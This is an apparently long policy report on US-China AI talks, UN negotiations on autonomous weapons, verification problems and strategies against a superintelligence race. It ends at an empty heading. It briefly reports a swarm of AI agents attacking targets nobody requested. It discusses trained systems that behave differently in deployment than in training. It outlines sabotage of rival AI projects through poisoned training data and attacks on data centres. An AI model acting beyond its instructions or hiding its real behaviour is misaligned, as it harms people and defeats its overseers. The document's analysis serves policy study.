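Even a written version would be hard to check. Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show whether an officer approved a drone's target, and an army could change the relevant software setting within minutes. This fits the prediction that rivals who can't inspect each other will choose promises that require little of them. The Treasury can't give military orders, but Bessent's statement may still help if the Pentagon and the Chinese army turn it into orders for their own forces, because officers could then cite a rule when someone proposed removing an approval step.

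### Why the talks restarted

Alarm over AI models that can find software flaws gave both countries a new reason to talk. Anthropic announced one such model, Mythos, five weeks before Trump went to Beijing. Washington had to expect that a Chinese developer would build something similar and might publish it. Beijing could see that American companies had a tool for finding flaws in software that China also relied on, and that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access. Each government therefore had reason to fear harm from the other country's models, including harm caused by accidents or by criminals whom neither government controlled.

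ChinaTechNews.com reported that prominent people in technology and politics in the United States had called for stricter regulation for weeks before the September announcement. Bessent later spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

The diplomatic schedule explains at least as much of the timing as the flaws do. Trump had agreed to visit Beijing before Anthropic announced Mythos, and the two leaders planned four meetings in 2026, the last at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. Officials needed results to announce at each meeting. The September list included items as minor as the arrival of two pandas at the Atlanta zoo, so an AI dialogue with no agreed limits was easy to add. The flaws probably influenced what the governments chose to discuss more than their decision to meet.

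The American government also wanted talks that would not slow its own companies. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, Berkowitz reported. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump agreed to the alert system in September but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI. A warning channel suits these views because it does not require developers to change anything until something has gone wrong.

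Because the United States and China were rivals, arranging to warn each other about runaway programs became a matter for summits, where a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs could interrupt it. Two friendly countries that used the same software would also want such warnings, but their engineers could probably arrange them without involving their presidents.

### New chip rules in the same week

On Monday 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department issued its rule against Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, which took effect on the day of the meeting. Bessent saw no contradiction between the rule and the meeting. He said that keeping a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the understanding on human involvement had nothing to do with competition. His own department had helped to write the rule,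 so the timing can't be blamed on one part of the government working against another's talks.

Domestic politics also pushed the administration towards tighter controls. Bessent and Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had disagreed openly about chips after a scandal at Nvidia, and many members of Congress wanted stricter limits. The president was about to appear publicly with Xi and had a reason to show that he was not giving away American technology.

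The rule still risked Chinese retaliation. In October 2025 Beijing had answered an extension of American sanctions with its widest controls on rare earths. This time the United States was restricting rented chips while leaving the H200 on sale to approved Chinese buyers, and Bessent said that China had ordered few of them. Both governments also had a trade truce to protect, which they had extended by two months in September. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention chips, which suggests that Beijing did not want the new rule to spoil the summit.

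The rule may make the dialogue less useful, though, because Chinese officials asked how they test their best models may suspect that their answers will help Washington design the next restriction.

### What the talks should aim for

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, who write on technology policy, favour an exchange of technical practice, which is close to what Bessent said he expected. The plan in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) includes sharing methods of testing models. For example, each country could explain how it checks whether a model will help someone attack a power station, and adopt the other's method if it works better. Specialists can do this without settling any political dispute.

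Sharing safety methods with a rival has a Cold War precedent. In 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was putting on its nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviet Union would consider doing the same. Such locks make a weapon safer without making it more powerful. AI tests are harder to separate from the technology's dangerous uses, because a good set of hacking problems can also train a model to hack. Sharing test results would also reveal who is ahead. In Stafford and colleagues' model, safer technology can raise the total danger because cautious states deploy it sooner. States therefore have reason to choose carefully what they share, but this is a poor reason to hide from a rival a fault that could hurt everyone.

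Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, puts red lines and crisis management first. The Lima pledge is a red line, and the incident channel is a crisis management tool. Governments might add a promise not to let AI agents attack each other's nuclear command systems. This would be easier to police than a promise about human approval, because the victim might detect the attack. But it could be hard to prove who had sent the agent or whether the attack was deliberate.

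Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants talks to produce constraints on both sides. This is the only one of the three aims that would directly limit what the two countries build or use, and it is also the most demanding. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, an exchange of views can't sustain such an agreement. Even if it is a stag hunt, officials need a way to find out whether their rival has held back. Neither government has offered one in its public statements on the talks, and Trump has shown little interest in limits on American developers.

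Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, call for something more basic, "a habit of talking", in the full title of *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). Crisis management has the strongest case for coming first, because a working channel would be valuable even if the other two efforts failed. The danger is that governments will stop there, since a hotline lets leaders announce progress without giving anything up. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported on an October discussion at Brookings about how to run the talks, but it is harder for each government to decide what it would be willing to trade in them.

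### Lessons from Cold War hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It was a pair of teleprinters, though popular accounts call it a red telephone. The agreement specified the cable route, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end, and operators tested the line every hour. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help the USS *Liberty*, a ship that Israeli forces had attacked.

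A 1971 agreement is closer to what Trump and Xi have in mind. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war. This gave officials a threshold for notification, which the AI channel still lacks. In 1972 the two navies agreed to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships, to use common signals and to meet every year to discuss incidents. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when most other contacts had suffered.

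These agreements did not depend on trust. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, so each gained by sending true warnings, and a captain could see for himself whether a Soviet ship had cut across his bow. States also gain by sending true warnings about AI incidents, but they mostly can't check each other's compliance, because nobody outside an army can see how much of a decision its software made.

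China's record with hotlines is another reason for caution. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials struggled to reach anyone in Beijing with authority to talk. China suspended several military channels in 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has often cut off contact during disputes, when Washington most wants it. An AI channel would be more dependable if technical staff ran and tested it every day, as the teleprinter operators did, so that answering a warning did not require a political decision.

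## International talks on military AI and autonomous weapons

Governments address limits on military AI through UN talks on autonomous weapons, votes in the UN General Assembly, and voluntary declarations. About a hundred states want to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons or are open to it, but most of the countries best able to build such weapons are not.

| | How states decide | Whom the result binds | Latest result |
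|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Consensus of 128 states | States that ratify a new protocol | November 2026: two years to draft an "instrument" |
| UN General Assembly | Majority vote | Nobody, though a vote can start treaty negotiations | October 2026: 163 votes for a resolution on autonomous weapons |
| Declarations and summits | Each government chooses whether to sign | Nobody | February 2026: 35 signatures at A Coruña |

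States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. It has five protocols, each with rules for one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, but they decide by consensus, so any member can block a sixth protocol to cover them.

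### What the expert group drafted

In 2023 the Convention's members told a group of government experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This let the group draft rules while leaving open whether they would be legally binding. By December 2025 the group had provisionally agreed on a definition. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

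The group's 2025 drafts would ban autonomous weapons that can't be used in line with the laws of war, such as those that can't tell soldiers from civilians. They would allow other autonomous weapons under conditions, including limits on the kinds of target, the area and the length of the mission. People would have to keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

These rules would treat three drones differently.

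| Drone | Who selects the target | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a lorry that its pilot picked on the screen | Pilot | Outside the definition |
| Searches for air-defence radars for 20 minutes over an area without civilians | Software | Allowed under conditions |
| Searches a city for people who seem to be armed | Software | Banned, if states agree that nobody could use it lawfully |

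With the first drone, the pilot identifies and selects the lorry, and the software only carries out the attack. The ordinary laws of war still apply, so the pilot needs good reason to think that the lorry is a military target. But if the software loses the lorry behind a tree and locks on to another, it has selected a target that no person chose. A rule requiring such a drone to abort when it loses its target would deal with this better than a longer definition.

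A camera like the third drone's can't reliably distinguish a fighter from a farmer with a tool, or from a soldier trying to surrender. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people. The drafts are weaker. They would ban only weapons that can't be used lawfully, and each state would review its own weapons, so a government could decide that its software was good enough.

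The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, though the report left out some of the group's progress. By then, more than 70 states had supported using the draft elements as a basis for negotiations. Treaty supporters and opponents both accepted the report, and *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the lawyers' blog EJIL: Talk!, asked in its subtitle whether the states had reached "Consensus Without Agreement".

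### The review conference of November 2026

The Convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol the same year. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

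A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is specific enough that other delegates could dispute any errors.

1. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda.
2. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
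3. On Friday afternoon the text proposed a "framework protocol", mainly to restate existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what that was.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states were considering whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

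The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's reported objection removed almost exactly what he wanted. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

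The new mandate is some progress because it calls for an instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate called for elements of one. But Russia or the United States can still veto the instrument in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. After the Convention's members failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, Canada led other states to a separate treaty in 1997. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, but the UN General Assembly adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China joined that treaty in 2020.

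A treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia. States may therefore abandon even an established ban if they fear a neighbour that never joined it.

### Votes in the General Assembly

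The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December.

| Vote | For–against–abstaining | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 2023 | 164–5–8 | Russia, India, Belarus, Mali, Niger | China, Israel, Iran, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
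| Assembly, 2024 | 166–3–15 | Russia, Belarus, North Korea | China, India, Israel, Iran, Ukraine, Poland and nine others |
| Assembly, 2025 | 164–6–7 | United States, Russia, Israel and three others | China and six others |

The 2023 votes come from the United Nations, the 2024 list of countries from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), and the 2025 totals from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for the next resolution in committee, seven more than the 156 that Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reported for the 2025 committee vote.

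Support for a treaty is smaller than these majorities suggest. A state can vote for a resolution that expresses concern about an arms race and still oppose a ban on a weapon it wants to buy. Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, which all have reason to fear Russia, were among the states that abstained in 2024. Their abstentions fit the security dilemma, since a state that expects to fight a larger army may not want to be the first to give up a cheap weapon. The next year, abstentions fell by more than half, so these states may have become less cautious.

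The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the 2025 one. The arrival of the Trump administration explains this change better than rivalry with China alone, since the two countries were competing throughout.

The Assembly also votes on military AI more broadly. In November 2025 its committee approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. That resolution proposed only three days of informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. The committee also approved a resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the United States and Russia opposed both resolutions, although the United States had agreed with China a year earlier that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

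### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China, Russia and India had not. Endorsing states promise to have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test systems, train people not to trust them too readily, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration does not ban any weapons. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage later in 2023.

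The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number, without China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed it, but the United States and China did not.

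The A Coruña declaration's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. States would also share information about how they oversee military AI, but only where national security allows.

Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted restrictions but feared limiting themselves more than their adversaries did. This is a good argument against a binding ban that nobody can check, but it is a weaker explanation for refusing to sign at A Coruña, where the declaration was voluntary and a state could sign it and give up almost nothing. The Biden administration had endorsed similar promises while competing with the same rival. But a month before the summit, Hegseth had listed testing among the "blockers" to military AI, so the Trump administration would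 have had trouble endorsing a declaration that supported testing.

### What each side wants

American officials prefer voluntary standards. They have argued for years that the laws of war already apply and that autonomy can spare civilians by making attacks more accurate. A weapon that aborted whenever it detected civilians might be safer than an artillery shell. But that benefit depends on the weapon's design, and voluntary standards don't require manufacturers to design it that way.

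Russia also maintains that existing law is adequate. In a 2024 working paper cited by JURIST, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The laws of war require commanders to attack only military targets, but they don't specify how much control a person must have over a weapon that chooses targets itself. Russia has an interest in keeping such weapons legal, because it has probably used them in Ukraine. Israel joined Russia and the United States in opposing binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

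Since 2018, China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper it proposed banning only "unacceptable" weapons, meaning those that meet all five of these criteria: they are lethal, act without any human intervention, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn to exceed what people expect of them. No sensible military would want a weapon it couldn't stop, so China could accept this ban without cancelling any useful programme. China has justified its caution partly by arguing that countries need to agree on a definition first.

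India argues that a binding treaty is premature and that the Convention is the right place for the talks. India has two nuclear-armed rivals, China and Pakistan. Pakistan, the weaker of the two, has long supported a ban, and told the November conference that the conference's decision would determine whether the Convention was credible. A ban might suit Pakistan because India can afford to spend far more on new weapons, but this doesn't make Pakistan's humanitarian arguments wrong.

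Treaty supporters argue that governments wrote existing laws for human decisions. If software picks the wrong target, a court may be unable to blame the commander, who didn't choose it, or the programmer, who wasn't there. The ICRC wants binding rules to preserve "meaningful human control". In August, The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted a warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Supporters also fear that cheap autonomous weapons will spread to armed groups. A treaty could slow that spread by restricting transfers, but couldn't prevent it.

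### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count missiles, check their identification numbers and compare the results with declared totals. Satellites could monitor the silos between visits.

Counting drones reveals little about their autonomy. The same drone can attack a target its pilot chose or search for its own, depending on its software. An army could show inspectors one version of the software and install another on thousands of drones at once after they leave. Armies also have good reason to refuse software inspections, because an enemy who knows how the software recognises a tank can work out how to disguise one.

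Some weapons bans appear to work without inspections. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, provides for none, and no army has used such lasers widely. But armies had little need for them, whereas every army has a practical reason to want autonomous drones, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also had no inspections, and it failed to stop the Soviet Union from secretly running a huge weapons programme after joining.

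In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who favour a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed that armies keep records that inspectors could check after a disputed attack.

1. The control station records the video, the time and the operator's approval of each attack.
2. A computer calculates a hash from the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record.
3. The army gives the hash to an international body. The hash doesn't reveal what the record contains.
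4. If another state challenges an attack, inspectors ask for that record, recalculate the hash and see whether it matches.

A match would prove that nobody had altered the record since the army submitted the hash, but not that the record was true. An army could fake approvals or leave some drones out of the system. Still, officers would have to start lying before they knew which attacks would cause a scandal, which is harder than inventing an excuse afterwards. Such imperfect evidence could help if the states are in a stag hunt, but much less if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

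States could also restrict activities that outsiders can observe, such as exports of autonomous weapons or their use in cities. Victims and journalists could document an attack in a city, though they might not be able to prove that software chose the target.

### Who sets the rules for AI

Governments also compete over which institution should lead on AI. In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published *Winning the Race*, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to host in Shanghai. Li said that AI could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology, especially with developing countries. This would give China influence over standards and bring its companies customers.

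The following month the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all UN members. Neither covers military AI. China supports a leading role for the UN, where developing countries have most of the votes. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

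Countries do not simply divide into American and Chinese camps in this contest. On 25 November 2026 another UN committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported a vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after both the United States and the European Union objected. Four weeks earlier, the resolution on autonomous weapons had received more than twice as many votes in favour.

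## Proposals for avoiding a race to superintelligence

Diplomacy from 2024 to 2026 did not limit how powerful an AI model anyone may train. Three strategies for avoiding a race to superintelligence would go further. A cautious country could get far enough ahead to take precautions without losing its lead, rivals could threaten to sabotage each other's projects, or governments could agree to limit training and verify compliance. Supporters of these strategies disagree mostly about how a rival would react.

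### Why racing could backfire

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence risks losing the race, provoking a war, or winning and then losing control of the AI it has built.

Tests of what AI systems can do are often inaccurate, so two governments could go to war each expecting to win. A government might also attack early to stop a rival's project. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this for now, because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine two nuclear powers going to war over a data centre that seems harmless. But the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. A race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

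The risk of losing control comes from the way developers train AI. They reward a system for what it does without knowing why it does it, so a system that behaved well in training may behave differently in use. A race leaves less time to study this problem, and each additional developer makes a fatal mistake more likely. If five developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer decides for everyone.

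The usual objection to slowing down is that if careful countries do so, an authoritarian one will reach superintelligence first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives this as one reason why stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that powerful AI could end repressive governments' dependence on human enforcers.

This is a strong argument against slowing down alone. Chinese models are seven or eight months behind, so if only America halted, it could lose its lead within a year. The argument is weaker against limits that bind both countries, unless one of them can cheat. Rendall and colleagues also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in America.

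### Getting ahead to buy time

Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing. The paper argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened chip controls, stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models and adopted AI faster themselves. Anthropic would gain commercially from these measures. The company expects a close race to make both developers and governments less careful. It also reported that only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

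A country with a lead in AI would still have to use it to improve safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024 that the United States should "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra safety work at the critical stage. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the government cares about safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

Amodei (2026) has since tried to show how a lead in AI might be used to slow development. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, democracies to coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and governments to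 seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The November essay announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei proposed that the law require all frontier companies to wait at least 60 to 90 days.

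### How much time the delays buy

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated the effect of these measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
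|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Fully automated AI research 2 weeks later, most office work 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60–90) | Fully automated AI research 2 months later, most office work 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's staff and existing models keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the run that starts in January can use them. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. All these figures depend on one group's view of how AI speeds up AI research, so the two sets of estimates don't confirm each other.

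*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In calendar time, six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of such a lead. If the forecasters are right, Anthropic effectively lost only about 1 percent of its lead, and the pause gained very little time. The pause could still be worthwhile for what staff do during it, such as securing the model weights, since theft would erase the lead.

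The proposed law would also fall short of the year or two of delay that Amodei wanted. If waiting 60 days yields 126 days of delay, a full year of delay would require waiting about 174 days, and probably more, because in this model each extra day of waiting adds less delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day pledge to a driver near a cliff in thick fog slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the company winning the race decide how fast it should go. Amodei's answer is the proposed legislation, which would allow the government to block a model's training or release.

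### Whether a lead would last

After four years of chip controls, the American lead is well under a year, so a lead of 12 to 24 months would be a large improvement, but it might still be too short. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe requires many years of slower progress, far longer than any likely lead over China. Anthropic itself rejects the word "race" because it implies a finish line. If there is none, the leader must stay ahead indefinitely, and every precaution that slows it down shortens its lead.

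Anthropic expects talks with China on safety to go best when the United States is far ahead. The early nuclear age is a discouraging precedent for this view. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its weapons once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries agreed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. The Soviet leaders had other reasons to refuse in 1946, but a country that is behind has good reason to suspect rules written by the one ahead.

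### Deterrence by sabotage

A large lead might also tempt the rival to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its proposal on that temptation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the contractor Scale AI. They argue that other states would have reason to stop a superintelligence project whether its owner kept control of the AI or lost it. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers.

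Deterrence would work like this.

1. A state watches its rival's AI projects, for instance by hacking a company's messaging software or its researchers' phones.
2. It makes clear that it will disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance.
3. It prepares secret attacks, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong without interference, which would help to hide the cause.
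4. It also prepares open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort that the authors think is probably unnecessary, physical attacks.
5. The rival expects its project to fail and so does not attempt it.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the superpowers, whether or not their leaders recognise it. Their example of secret sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear programme. It wrecked perhaps a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them and continued, so one successful attack may only delay a programme.

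### Objections to sabotage, and the replies

Critics doubt that states could agree on what would justify an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a bid for AI dominance might look like any other large training run. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spell out in advance each step of their response, from espionage to missiles, but this would not settle which AI projects would trigger it. They acknowledge that defining those thresholds is a hard problem with no purely technical solution.

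Timing makes this worse, because sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, whereas a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI doing its own research could compress a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, a project would make ten months' worth of normal progress while an intelligence agency spent one month confirming its evidence, but an agency that acted sooner might attack a project that posed no threat.

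A state might also hide its project or spread it across many sites. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's work. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, cost several hundred billion dollars and be very hard to cool or expand. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it. This is a good answer to the concern about underground projects, but it applies less well to training spread over many ordinary data centres.

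The risk of escalation may be the hardest to remove. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states improve their cyberattacks, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. But companies have strong reasons to make their systems harder to break into. Anthropic delayed its model partly to protect the weights from theft, and the same protection could block the sabotage that this kind of deterrence relies on.

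Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope states will accept inspections to avoid being attacked by mistake, and they dismiss a treaty as "toothless" if it isn't backed by verification and the threat of force.

### A treaty that limits training

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence built with present methods likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

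The treaty would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would prohibit training another model like it, though people could keep using existing models.

Enforcement would depend on controlling chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Someone running 16 H100s at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed could break the monitoring rule in about 18 days, by performing 10²² operations, but would need about five years to perform the 10²⁴ operations that would break the ban.

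Governments would build a register of chips from sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Inspectors would stay at the monitored sites to check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of this work. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes that chips report their use directly to an international agency.

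The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods cut the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the ban would no longer stop it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and propose monitoring them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

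| Part of the treaty | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Extra duties in the EU for models above 10²⁵ operations | A ban, or any threshold that Washington and Beijing share |
| Chip register | Makers' sales records and export licences | An international register that includes chips already sold or smuggled |
| Inspections | Outside evaluators inside some companies | A right to inspect another country's data centres |
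| On-chip checks | Early work on chips that report how they are used | A version that a hostile owner can't defeat |
| Research limits | National secrecy rules for nuclear research | Agreed limits on AI research |

The most serious gap is the chips that governments have already lost track of. A thousand hidden H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and CNAS estimates that smugglers took at least 10,000 chips to China in 2024.

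The treaty may also be late, because Scher and colleagues designed it to take effect before any AI could do much of the work of AI research. They wrote that if such a system already existed, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which would require more intrusive checks. Amodei's September essay describes AI's growing ability to build its successors as the main cause of faster progress, so a treaty signed now would probably need those controls.

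### How nuclear inspection compares

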